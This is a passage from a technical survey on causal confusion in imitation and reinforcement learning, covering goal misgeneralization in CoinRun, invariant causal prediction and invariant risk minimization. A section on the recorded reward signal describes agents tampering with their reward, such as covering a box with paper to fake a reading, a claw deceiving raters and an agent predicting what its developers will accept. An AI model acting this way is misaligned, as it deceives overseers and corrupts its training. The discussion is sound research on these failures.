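Kumor and colleagues' *sequential $\pi$-backdoor criterion* works backwards from the last action. It checks that action, replaces the expert's choice with the imitator's, and then checks the previous action in the altered graph. Each action must either pass the one-action test or have no remaining effect on the reward, as when a later action can correct a mistake. The criterion is again sufficient and necessary, and an algorithm can check it in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

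The necessity half of these theorems is a worst-case result. A graph counts as non-imitable if there is even one compatible model in which every imitator fails, and the examples with rewards of 0.5 and 1 were built to be such models. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four graphs. For the non-imitable graph, imitators that used everything they could observe missed the expert's average reward by only 0.19% on average.

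Later work has relaxed some practical limits. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) studies graphs in which some independences hold only in certain contexts, such as when a driver ignores tail lights on an empty road. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) deals with tasks of a thousand steps or more, where the set of inputs would otherwise grow with every step. The paper proves that if the relevant influences, including hidden confounding, reach back at most $k$ steps and the mechanisms stay the same throughout, an input set worked out on a graph of $k+1$ steps also satisfies the sequential criterion over the whole task.

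All these criteria require a causal graph. Pfrommer and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, while Kumor and colleagues reply in effect that it is a fundamental requirement whenever there are hidden variables. The causal hierarchy theorem partly supports Kumor and colleagues, since it shows that some causal assumption is unavoidable, but that assumption need not be a complete graph.

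### When an imitator takes its own actions as evidence

In the two-coin example, the expert's first action reveals $U_1$ to anyone watching, but the imitator's first action reveals nothing. An imitator that overlooks this difference can make mistakes even when it has excellent evidence.

Suppose a hidden fair coin $U$ stays fixed for a whole episode. The expert knows $U$ and chooses $A = U$ at every step. After each action, an indicator shows the value of $U$ with 90% accuracy. A sequence model trained on the recordings predicts each action from everything that came before. The first recorded action reveals $U$, so the indicator adds no information, and the model correctly predicts that the expert will repeat that action.

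Now let the model choose the actions itself. Its first action is a guess. If it happens to choose 1, it treats that choice as the expert's, which gives

$$P(U{=}1 \mid a_1{=}1) = 1,$$

and it goes on choosing 1 whatever the indicator shows. It earns nothing at all in half of its episodes.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), call this a delusion because the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. They were prompted by the success of large language models, which also predict what comes next from what came before. They solve the problem by treating each action as an intervention once the model has generated it. In the example, $P(U{=}1 \mid do(a_1{=}1))$ is still 0.5, and a single indicator reading of 1 raises it to 0.9. The second action, if it follows that reading, is right 90% of the time, and the fourth, if it follows the majority of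 the first three readings, is right 97% of the time.

Calculating with interventions requires a causal model, which the recordings do not supply. Ortega and colleagues propose training with *counterfactual teaching signals*, in which the expert supplies the action it would have taken in the learner's place. They note that conditioning on one's own past actions does no harm if no hidden variable influences both actions and observations, and they expect self-delusion not to significantly affect many practical domains.

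### Recovering hidden context from history

With the indicator, an imitator that treats its actions correctly gradually learns what the expert knew from the start. Swamy and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of case, with an expert who sees a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode and an imitator whose policy depends on the history so far. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, turn their abstract bound on the imitator's losses into a concrete one. Over $T$ steps, with actions of dimension $d$, the expert's total reward exceeds the imitator's by at most

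$$T^2\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}} + 2\delta\right).$$

$\varepsilon$ is the error left over from training, and $\delta$ measures how much the history leaves unknown about the context. More recordings can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. The one-step coin example has no history to learn from, so $\delta$ stays large. The bound can also be very loose, because it uses a single $\delta$ for the whole episode even if the context becomes clear after a few steps.

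Shao and colleagues then add noise that not even the expert can see. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff at the time, also affect the final price. If $s_t$ is the state, $u_t^o$ the context that the expert sees and $u_t^\varepsilon$ the noise, the recorded action is

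$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon.$$

The best an imitator can hope for is the expert's average intended action given the history $h_t$, written $\pi_h(h_t)$. Predicting the recorded action from $h_t$ gives the wrong answer, because the noise in the action is correlated with the noise in recent states. Shao and colleagues assume that noise at times $k$ steps apart is independent. The older history $h_{t-k}$ then carries no information about the present noise, which therefore averages out to zero:

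$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

The algorithm searches for a policy that satisfies this equation. The older history serves as an *instrumental variable*, a quantity related to the input but not to the hidden noise.

The method works less well as $k$ grows, because earlier events predict the present less well. In the ticket-pricing simulation, its advantage over a method that ignores the hidden context had nearly disappeared at $k = 20$. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that $k$ generally cannot be verified from data and that the noise may not simply add to the action, especially in healthcare. Even if every assumption holds, the hidden variables cannot be identified, so the imitator learns what the expert would do on average after a given history but not the context that led the expert to act that way.

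### Covariate shift as a rival explanation

A rival explanation, associated with Spencer and colleagues (2021), is that imitators fail because of covariate shift caused by feedback. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists their work under covariate shift and that of de Haan and colleagues under spurious correlations. In *covariate shift*, inputs become more or less common but the correct response to each stays the same. Feedback causes it because an imitator's actions help determine what it sees next. For example, a small steering error takes a car slightly outside the recorded situations, where another error is more likely. If the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and an error can spoil all the steps that follow, its losses can grow roughly as $T^2\varepsilon$, even without confounding.

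The two readings of the dashboard light example are more similar than they appear. De Haan and colleagues present causal misidentification as an effect of distributional shift, and they accept that nuisance correlations are harmless as long as nothing shifts. The expert also responds the same way to a given road and light everywhere, as covariate shift requires. The problem is that the recordings contain too few cases in which the light is on and there is no reason to brake. With enough of these cases, ordinary regression would learn to ignore the light.

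The readings still lead to different predictions. If feedback is the problem, an imitator that uses only the true causes should still deteriorate over long episodes, and recordings that cover more situations should help. If the problem is reliance on the wrong variable, masking that variable should help even without new recordings, and the failure should also appear when something other than the imitator's own behaviour changes the correlation. If the expert sees a hidden context, more recordings of the same kind should not help.

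Tagor and colleagues' experiments show signs of both failures. They trained imitators to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, using demonstrations in which wind disturbed both the robot and its compass. When the wind pattern changed, all four methods that used the compass had a success rate of 0%. Without the compass, the same four methods succeeded in 74% to 91% of attempts on the medium maze, where the expert succeeded in 88%. When the wind matched the demonstrations, three of the methods earned similar returns with and without the compass. Feedback was present then too, so the change in the wind is the likelier cause of the 0% success rate. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because those three methods practise in the environment during training and can learn to recover from their own errors.

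The fourth method, behavioural cloning, does not practise. Without the misleading sensor, it reached 89% of the expert's success rate on the medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, and 71% on a large maze, where they took about 700. It reached only 31% on a humanoid maze, where they took over 1,000, although a humanoid is also harder to control. This decline is consistent with compounding errors, and removing the sensor did not prevent it.

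Covariate shift cannot explain the delusion about the coin and the indicator, because covariate shift by definition leaves the correct response to each input unchanged, and here that response changes. The history in which the first action was 1 and the indicator then showed 0 makes up 5% of the recordings, so the imitator was trained on it. In the recordings, the correct next action after this history is always 1, because the expert knew the coin. When the imitator has only guessed 1, the correct next action after the same history is 0 with probability 0.9.

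DAgger, the standard remedy for covariate shift, still works here. In this algorithm, the imitator acts and the expert supplies the right action at each point the imitator reaches. The expert's answers then come from episodes in which the first action was only a guess, so the imitator learns to rely on the indicator. Shao and colleagues also note that such queries can deal with hidden confounders. Success with DAgger is therefore poor evidence for either reading. Masking a suspect input while leaving the recordings unchanged is a more informative test.

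## Goal misgeneralization as confounding in the training environment

In CoinRun, a reinforcement learner's ability to try actions and see the resulting rewards doesn't help it find out what produces the reward, and the causal graph shows why. This ability would seem to give it a large advantage over an imitator, which has to work out what an expert was reacting to.

### What the learner can and cannot set

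In the causal graph of CoinRun, the level design $L$ sets the positions of the coin, $C$, and the wall, $W$, and the reward $R$ depends on the coin and the agent's path $A$. The wall can affect the reward only by affecting where the agent goes, but walls and rewards still go together in training along the route

$$W \leftarrow L \rightarrow C \rightarrow R,$$

in which $L$ is the confounder.

The learner intervenes on $A$ when it chooses a policy $\pi$. It never intervenes on $L$. Its average reward under the coin rule is

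$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) = \sum_{l} P(l)\, P_\pi(\text{path reaches } C \mid l),$$

and under the wall rule it is the same sum with $W$ in place of $C$. If the coin is at the wall in every level that the generator produces, the two sums agree term by term. This is true of every policy, including the terrible ones. A new policy changes both sums by the same amount, and only a change in $P(l)$ could separate them.

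Two copies of one network could be trained with the same random seeds, one rewarded for coins and the other for walls. If the two rewards are equal at every step, both copies make the same updates and finish with identical weights. More exploration would not make them differ, because both copies would explore in the same way and earn the same rewards.

### How much a wall-seeker loses

Suppose now that the generator occasionally puts the coin somewhere else, in a share $e$ of levels. Let $q$ be the chance that an agent heading for the wall still touches the coin in those levels. A collected coin counts as 1, and we assume for now that both kinds of agent always reach their targets.

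| Level | Share of levels | Coin-seeker earns | Wall-seeker earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the wall | $1-e$ | 1 | 1 |
| Coin elsewhere | $e$ | 1 | $q$ |

The coin-seeker averages 1 and the wall-seeker averages $(1-e) + eq$, so the gap is

$$1 - \big[(1-e) + eq\big] = e(1-q).$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $q = 0.3$, the wall-seeker misses the coin about once in 71 episodes, so it averages 0.986 and the gap is 0.014. If it also fell into pits in 5% of levels, it could gain about as much by reducing that rate to 3.6% as by switching to the right goal.

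The value of $q$ depends on the game, and in CoinRun it seems to be high. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple policy that only moves or jumps right, and it collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins. If $q$ is 0.555, the gap shrinks to about 0.009.

If the coin-seeker does not always succeed, the gap is $e(s-q)$, where $s$ is its success rate in levels with a misplaced coin. An agent that is still bad at leaving the main route might have an $s$ no higher than $q$. Such an agent earns no extra reward by seeking the coin until it improves.

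Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, then at least one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the true goal. This is because a proxy-seeker loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the rest, so its average loss in training cannot exceed the share of distinguishing levels. In the coin example with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $q = 0.3$, a wall-seeker stays within tolerance until $e$ reaches about 0.029. If every level after deployment has a misplaced coin, the same agent loses 0.7 per episode, which is 50 times its training loss at $e = 0.02$.

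The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and training won't necessarily produce it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved their agents' behaviour, so a gap of this size can matter in practice.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the levels, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the graph, the adversary intervenes on $L$, which the learner cannot do. Against a wall-seeker, the adversary would pick only levels with misplaced coins, raising the gap from $e(1-q)$ to $1-q$, or from 0.014 to 0.7. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this standard is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward under any mixture of the available levels.

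### Goal misgeneralization as a kind of causal confusion

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning predictors that stay valid across varied environments might help an agent learn "the true cause of the reward". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, attribute the known small-scale examples of goal misgeneralization to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment. Some researchers go further and regard goal misgeneralization as a direct consequence of causal confusion. They consider it likely when a correlate of the reward is easier to learn than its cause.

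One argument for this view treats reward as a coarse language for describing tasks. "Get the coin" and "get to the wall" are different instructions, but in the training levels they produce the same sequence of rewards. The task is therefore ambiguous to the learner, which may learn the wrong one. As proposed remedies, a designer can intervene to find the true causal structure, vary the training data to weaken the correlation between the coin and the wall, or specify the task in richer terms, such as a sentence that names the coin. Varying the data is the simplest of these, but a designer who hasn't noticed a correlation can't be sure that the new data will break it.

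By the usual definition, the confounder is the level design and the wall is a proxy feature, although people who hold this view sometimes call the wall the confounding variable. Hiding the wall from the agent would therefore remove one proxy, but "move right" would still work just as well in every training level. Changing how the generator places coins would weaken both proxies.

The confounding graph explains well where the coin agent's mistake came from. It is less useful for working out how to prevent the mistake, and it does not fit some other cases at all.

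### Combinations that never occur

The usual remedy for confounding, which is to record the common cause and compare cases where it has the same value, does not help in CoinRun. The program that generates each level could easily store its full layout, but comparing levels of the same design would not separate the coin from the wall, because each design has one of each and the two are in the same place.

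Suppose levels come in three lengths, so that the wall can be at position 1, 2 or 3. To separate the contributions of the coin and the wall, the learner needs all nine combinations of positions, but the generator supplies only the three in which the positions match. Any adjustment formula then contains terms such as $P(R \mid C{=}1, W{=}2)$, for a fixed path, that are undefined under the training distribution. The positive-probability condition fails again here, which statisticians call a lack of *support*.

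So "confounding" correctly describes where the correlation comes from, but not why it is hard to tell whether the wall itself affects the reward. Adding variables to the causal graph does not help, because it adds no training levels. Ruling out an arrow from the wall to the reward would settle the question, but the designer would then have supplied the answer by hand.

The adversary doesn't help either if every level it can choose has the coin at the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes training can include levels that distinguish between the goals and that the reward in those levels is reliable.

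Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary algorithm, ACE, examined images from levels with misplaced coins but received no reward there. From these images it constructed two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. Unrewarded images can show that the two functions give different results, but not which function is correct, so a person chose between them by looking at one picture for each. Without that choice, the agent could at best hedge by maximizing the average of the two functions.

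### When the agent's behaviour creates the correlation

In the coin graph, only the generator determines how strongly the coin and the wall are correlated, but in many other tasks the agent's actions also affect this correlation.

In a hypothetical orchard, half the apples are red and half are green, and only red apples earn a reward. Half of each colour hang in the sun and half in the shade, so colour and sunlight are independent. If an agent happens to find a red apple in the sun on its first day and afterwards visits only sunlit red apples, colour and sunlight always go together in its data, and it can't tell from those data which one earns the reward. It could find out by trying a red apple in the shade. The correlation comes from the agent's selection of which apples to visit, not from a confounder in the orchard.

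An agent can also break up a correlation that the designer built in. Suppose that CoinRun let the agent push the coin, and that early in training a clumsy agent that tended to head for the wall knocked the coin away from it in 5% of episodes. With $q = 0.3$, heading for the wall would then lose this agent $0.05 \times 0.7 = 0.035$ reward per episode on average. If the agent later learned a cleaner route that left the coin alone until it arrived, the loss would fall to zero and the agent would get no more evidence against the wall rule. The quantity $e$ in the reward gap can therefore depend on the policy, because the gap for a wall-seeker is set by how often coins and walls separate in its own episodes. Langosco and colleagues make the related point that each update to the policy shifts the training distribution.

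A richer graph repairs this problem. It needs a variable for the policy, arrows from the policy to the actions, and arrows from each action to whatever the agent moves or sees next, repeated at every time step. Ordinary causal models can represent all of this, but identifiability then depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment. For example, an agent can identify the reward rule in the orchard if it wanders, but not otherwise.

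### Proxies that cause reward

In the maze with keys and chests, the proxy is no mere correlate. Let $K$ be the number of keys that the agent collects and $H$ the number of chests in the level. If the agent opens every chest it can, its reward is

$$R = \min(K, H).$$

In a training level with four keys and eight chests, each key adds one point, so an intervention that removed a key would lower the agent's score by one point. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, the first four keys add a point each and the last four add nothing. An agent could know the exact causal effect of a key in the training levels and still value keys too highly in the test level.

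Ngo and colleagues use this maze as an example of goal misgeneralization and attribute it to spurious correlation, but the correlation is not spurious in the causal sense. The same is true of their larger concern, that training on a wide range of tasks could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources such as money, because many real tasks require them. Resources do contribute to success at those tasks, so more varied training might do little to weaken the connection. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who care about food, which was also a cause of fitness. They add that such proxies tend to be rewarded more often than the goal they serve, which makes them easier to learn.

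Here the coin graph is simply the wrong graph, since it has no arrow from proxy to reward. A better one puts the number of opened chests, $O$, in between:

$$K \rightarrow O \rightarrow R, \qquad H \rightarrow O.$$

If $O$ is held fixed, an extra key changes nothing. The training data can reveal this, because an agent that has picked up a key but has not yet reached a chest has earned nothing for it. A learner that aimed for the variable closest to the reward would aim for chests and leave the surplus keys alone. (Whether ordinary training produces such a learner is a separate matter.)

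### The recorded reward signal

An opened chest is not the closest cause of the reward either. When an agent touches the coin, code detects the contact and records a 10, and the training algorithm updates the agent based on that number. "Pursue the nearest cause of reward" therefore refers to the recorded number, not the coin. This hardly matters in a video game where the agent can change the number only by touching the coin, but it matters a great deal for an agent that can interfere with the recording.

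Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed this argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), and Cohen and Hutter summarized it for The Decoder. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera records, so the agent has two hypotheses about which one determines its reward. It can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the box.

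The structure is the same as with the coin and the wall, but the result of the test is the reverse.

| Intervention | Intended rule predicts | Proxy rule predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved to the middle, agent runs past it to the wall | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Paper reading 1 placed over a box reading 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the coin produces evidence against the proxy, whereas covering the box with paper produces evidence against the intended rule. More interventional data would therefore correct the coin agent's goal but make this agent more confident in the wrong one. A designer could object that the paper interferes with the measurement, but the agent can't learn this from the reward.

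Cohen and Hutter's conclusion assumes that the agent is advanced enough to consider both hypotheses, that it has no strong built-in conviction in favor of the box, and that the test does not put much reward at risk. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, describes a similar problem with a simpler task, in which an agent earns reward for putting an apricot on a plate. The designers intended that using a real apricot would be the only practical way to produce the reward, but a capable enough agent would find other ways to produce the same input.

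Ngo and colleagues treat fixation on the feedback mechanism as a separate problem from spurious correlation. They also separate it from a badly chosen reward function, because interfering with the mechanism can earn a high reward whatever the function is. A simple trained system has already done something close to this. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained from human ratings to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. They class this as exploiting a flawed reward, but the causal chain resembles the one with the box, because the raters' view of the scene was causally closer to the reward than the ball was.

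The problem also arises when an agent only answers questions. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same report but have no direct record of sunshine. They cannot reward a match with something they do not observe, so the graph of the training set-up has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. An agent that gives its honest best guess and an agent that predicts which answer the developers would accept can earn the same reward throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training strategy does not discriminate between agents that perform optimally under every shift in the environment, it may produce the second kind of agent, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

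One reply is that agents do not learn the cause of reward in the first place. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and argues that training with reward need not produce one. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. The coin agents learned by such a method, so they could learn to run right without representing where their reward came from. Cohen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival models of which events lead to reinforcement, since they would otherwise fail at some tasks. The two positions are compatible if they concern different learners. A system that only strengthens what it has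 already tried is not reinforced for covering the box until it happens to cover it, whereas a system that plans with a model of its reward may consider doing so beforehand.

A richer graph helps with the signal only up to a point. It can show exactly where an agent could interfere by giving the box, the camera image and the recorded number separate nodes. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, uses this sort of analysis to support a design principle called current-RF optimization. The agent judges a plan's future consequences by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a plan that rewrites the function. This does not cover an agent that leaves the function alone and falsifies its inputs, as in the example of the sheet of paper, and preventing that takes a further principle. Both approaches require the designer to say which node the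 agent should care about. The reward can't identify that node, because every node on the path to the recorded number matches the number until someone interferes, and after that only the nodes beyond the interference still match it.

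## Theorems on interventions and data from several environments

Moving the coin away from the wall tests the wall rule, but only a designer who already suspects the wall would think to try it. A designer who has many candidate features and no reason to single one out needs to know how many experiments to run. Often nobody can run experiments, and the only evidence is data from several environments that happen to differ. There are theorems for both situations.

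### How many experiments identify a causal graph

Randomizing a variable means intervening to set it to a value drawn from a known distribution, independently of everything else. Any association that remains must come from the variable's effects. Three models fitted the records of the two coins equally well. Randomizing $X$ confirms or rules out the forward model. If it is ruled out, randomizing $Y$ distinguishes between the other two.

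Randomizing $X$ shows what $X$ affects but not what affects $X$. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, use this to count the experiments needed to determine a causal graph on $N$ variables. For any pair of variables, an experiment that randomizes exactly one of them shows whether it directly affects the other. An experiment that randomizes neither shows whether they are linked but not, in general, in which direction, and one that randomizes both reveals nothing about the pair. In the worst case, every pair needs one experiment that randomizes only one of the two variables and a second that randomizes only the other or neither.

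With one randomized variable per experiment, $N-1$ experiments are enough when there are more than two variables. If an experiment can randomize several variables independently at once, the number falls to

$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1,$$

which counts a round of passive observation as an experiment. In the worst case no strategy needs fewer.

One way to reach this number with eight variables is to label them 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in some digit, so some experiment randomizes exactly one of the pair. But all three experiments randomize variable 111, so a round of passive observation is needed to learn what affects it, making four experiments instead of seven. With only seven variables, 111 drops out and three experiments are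 enough. With 1,000 variables, 10 experiments are needed instead of 999.

These counts assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no selection, no feedback, and enough data from each experiment to establish every independence. They also assume that only the randomized variables' mechanisms change between experiments. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that $N$ single-variable experiments or $2\log_2 N$ joint ones suffice.

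To identify an objective, the designer needs to find only the arrows into the reward, rather than the whole graph. A single experiment can test all of these arrows if it randomizes every feature independently and does not intervene on the reward. In CoinRun, this would require a level generator that places the coin, the wall and the enemies independently, which would also produce the combinations missing from ordinary training levels. However, the designer has to list the features first, and any feature left off the list, such as the coin's colour, would still appear wherever the coin does.

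### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use the unplanned and only partly known differences between environments such as hospitals, countries and years. They start from the premise that a target's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, provided that no environment interferes with the target itself. If a set of predictors omits some of these causes or includes effects of the target, its relationship to the target generally changes between environments.

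In the linear version, the hypothesis for a set $S$ of predictors is that one vector of coefficients $\beta$ and one noise distribution $F$ fit every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = X^e_S\,\beta + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S.$$

*Invariant causal prediction* then works in three steps.

1. Test this hypothesis for every subset of the variables at a chosen error level $\alpha$, for example by checking whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in all environments.
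2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

Let $S^*$ be the true set of causes and $\hat S$ the reported set. The test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ passes, the intersection can't contain anything outside it, so

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof doesn't assume faithfulness or require knowing what changed between environments. The guarantee protects only against false inclusions, so a method that always reported the empty set would also satisfy it.

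As an example, suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0, v), \qquad Y := X_1 + \mathcal N(0, 1), \qquad X_2 := Y + \mathcal N(0, s).$$

In environment A, $v = 1$ and $s = 1$. In environment B, $v = 4$ and $s = 3$. The equation for $Y$ is the same in both. With unlimited data, the best linear predictions of $Y$ are as follows.

| Predictors | Environment A | Environment B | Passes? |
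|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error variance 2 | 0, error variance 5 | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$, error variance 1 | $X_1$, error variance 1 | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.67X_2$, error variance 0.67 | $0.63X_2$, error variance 1.88 | No |
| Both | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, error variance 0.5 | $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$, error variance 0.75 | No |

Only $\{X_1\}$ passes, so the method reports the cause and leaves out the effect, even though in environment A the effect predicts $Y$ better.

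The outcome depends on what changes between environments. If only $v$ had changed, the regression on both variables would have been $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ in each environment and would also have passed, but the intersection of the two passing sets would still have been $\{X_1\}$. If only $s$ had changed, the variance of $Y$ would have been 2 in both environments, the empty set would have passed, and the method would have reported nothing. Peters and colleagues observe that intervening on an effect of the target can only rule that variable out as a cause.

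They also give conditions under which the method finds every cause in a linear Gaussian model. One is that each variable other than the target has an environment that intervenes on it alone and does more than fix it at its usual average. Another is that there are two environments, and in the second, random disturbances affect every variable except the target. For some graphs, a single intervention on one well-placed cause is nearly always enough, the exception being when effects cancel exactly. For example, if $Y := X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon$ and $X_3$ tends to offset $X_2$, setting either of them to its average may leave the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, and then the empty set passes the invariance test.

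In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, invariant causal prediction kept false inclusions to the intended 5%, while every rival's error rate reached 40% or more. However, it missed some causes. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 cases, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

The method would give no answer for the coin and the wall if several generators made levels of different lengths but always put the coin at the wall. For a fixed path, the coin's position and the wall's position would predict the reward equally well in every environment. Both single-variable sets would pass, but they share no variable, so the method would report an empty set. This is the right result when environments differ only in irrelevant ways.

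Invariance also identifies the causes of whatever is recorded as the target. In the example of the box and the camera, with data from before and after someone covers the box, the method would correctly report the camera's reading, which is not what the designer cares about.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every subset is slow, since 20 variables already have over a million subsets, and it makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to learn the stable features instead. Their method, IRM, trains a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ that acts on those features. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

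$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible on those features in every environment at once. A representation that kept the background colour of animal photographs would fail if cows stood on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, because the best weight on green would differ. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

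$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The penalty is zero when a small rescaling of the output would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. The target is a linear function of some hidden features $Z_1$ plus independent noise, and the learner sees $d$ linear mixtures of $Z_1$ with other features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with anything. If the learner's representation $\Phi$ has rank $r$, and there are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments that differ in enough directions, then a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all valid ones. With $d = 10$ and $r = 5$, the theorem requires more than seven environments.

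In IRM, a valid environment may change any mechanism except the target's average response to its causes. The target's noise may grow or shrink within a finite range, which invariant causal prediction doesn't allow. But IRM lacks the intersection step that keeps invariant causal prediction from selecting an effect. In the linear example, if only $v$ changes, regressing on both variables satisfies the IRM constraint and gives an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for regressing on the cause alone. IRM therefore selects the predictor that uses the effect, however many such environments the data include.

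### Too few environments for the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out exactly when the linear version succeeds in a simple classification model. The label's frequency and its relation to the invariant features stay fixed, while the averages and variances of $d_e$ spurious features change with the environment. Given $E$ environments in which those averages are linearly independent as far as possible, the best solution of the IRM objective is the intended one if and only if

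$$E > d_e.$$

An example with two spurious features and two environments shows how the objective fails below this threshold. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$. In the first environment, colour averages $2y$ and brightness averages $y$. In the second, colour averages $y$ and brightness averages $2y$. The noise is the same in both. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages $3y$ with the same spread in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than one that ignores colour and brightness. In a new environment where the averages are $-2y$ and $-y$, the sum averages $-3y$, which points to the wrong label.

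A third training environment in which both features average $2y$ would expose this combination, because the sum would average $4y$ there. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and a combination of $d_e$ features can satisfy $d_e$ equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that below the threshold, if the spurious features are informative enough, a solution can ignore the invariant features and still beat the intended predictor in training. Results from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, a set of synthetic tests from 2021, fit this pattern, since every tested algorithm got worse on one three-environment problem as the number of spurious dimensions grew.

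The situation is worse for nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. It matches the intended predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty is exponentially small when there are many spurious features. But it can be wrong on about 97% of inputs in a sufficiently distant environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. This proves that the objective doesn't exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

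### Failures with enough environments

The practical version can fail even when there are more environments than spurious features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a two-bit model of a standard test in which images of handwritten digits carry a misleading colour. The digit disagrees with the label in a fixed share of cases, and the colour disagrees in a share $\beta$ that depends on the environment.

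When the digit is wrong in 25% of cases and the colour in 10% and 20%, the practical version correctly ignores the colour. But when the digit is wrong in 10% of cases and the colour in 20% and 25%, it relies on the colour even more than ordinary training does. In a test environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, its squared-error loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor.

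This happens because the penalty is zero whenever rescaling all the outputs together would not reduce the loss. Let $a$ be the output when the digit and the colour both indicate $+1$, and $b$ the output when the digit indicates $+1$ and the colour $-1$. The outputs for the opposite inputs are $-a$ and $-b$. The invariant predictor has $a = b = 0.8$, but the penalty is also zero for every value of $\beta$ when $a \approx 0.956$ and $b \approx 0.294$. Invariance would require cases with the same output to have the same average label in each environment. For the output 0.956, that average is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. Adding any number of environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 would not change which predictor is chosen.

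The full constraint, with an unrestricted classifier, does identify the invariant predictors here from any two different environments. Kamath and colleagues show that this result depends on how the family of environments is built. Two environments are almost always enough if the probabilities are analytic functions of an underlying parameter, but if the functions are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may leave later ones undetermined. With finite samples, small sampling errors usually mean that no useful predictor is exactly invariant.

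### Why the data need environment labels

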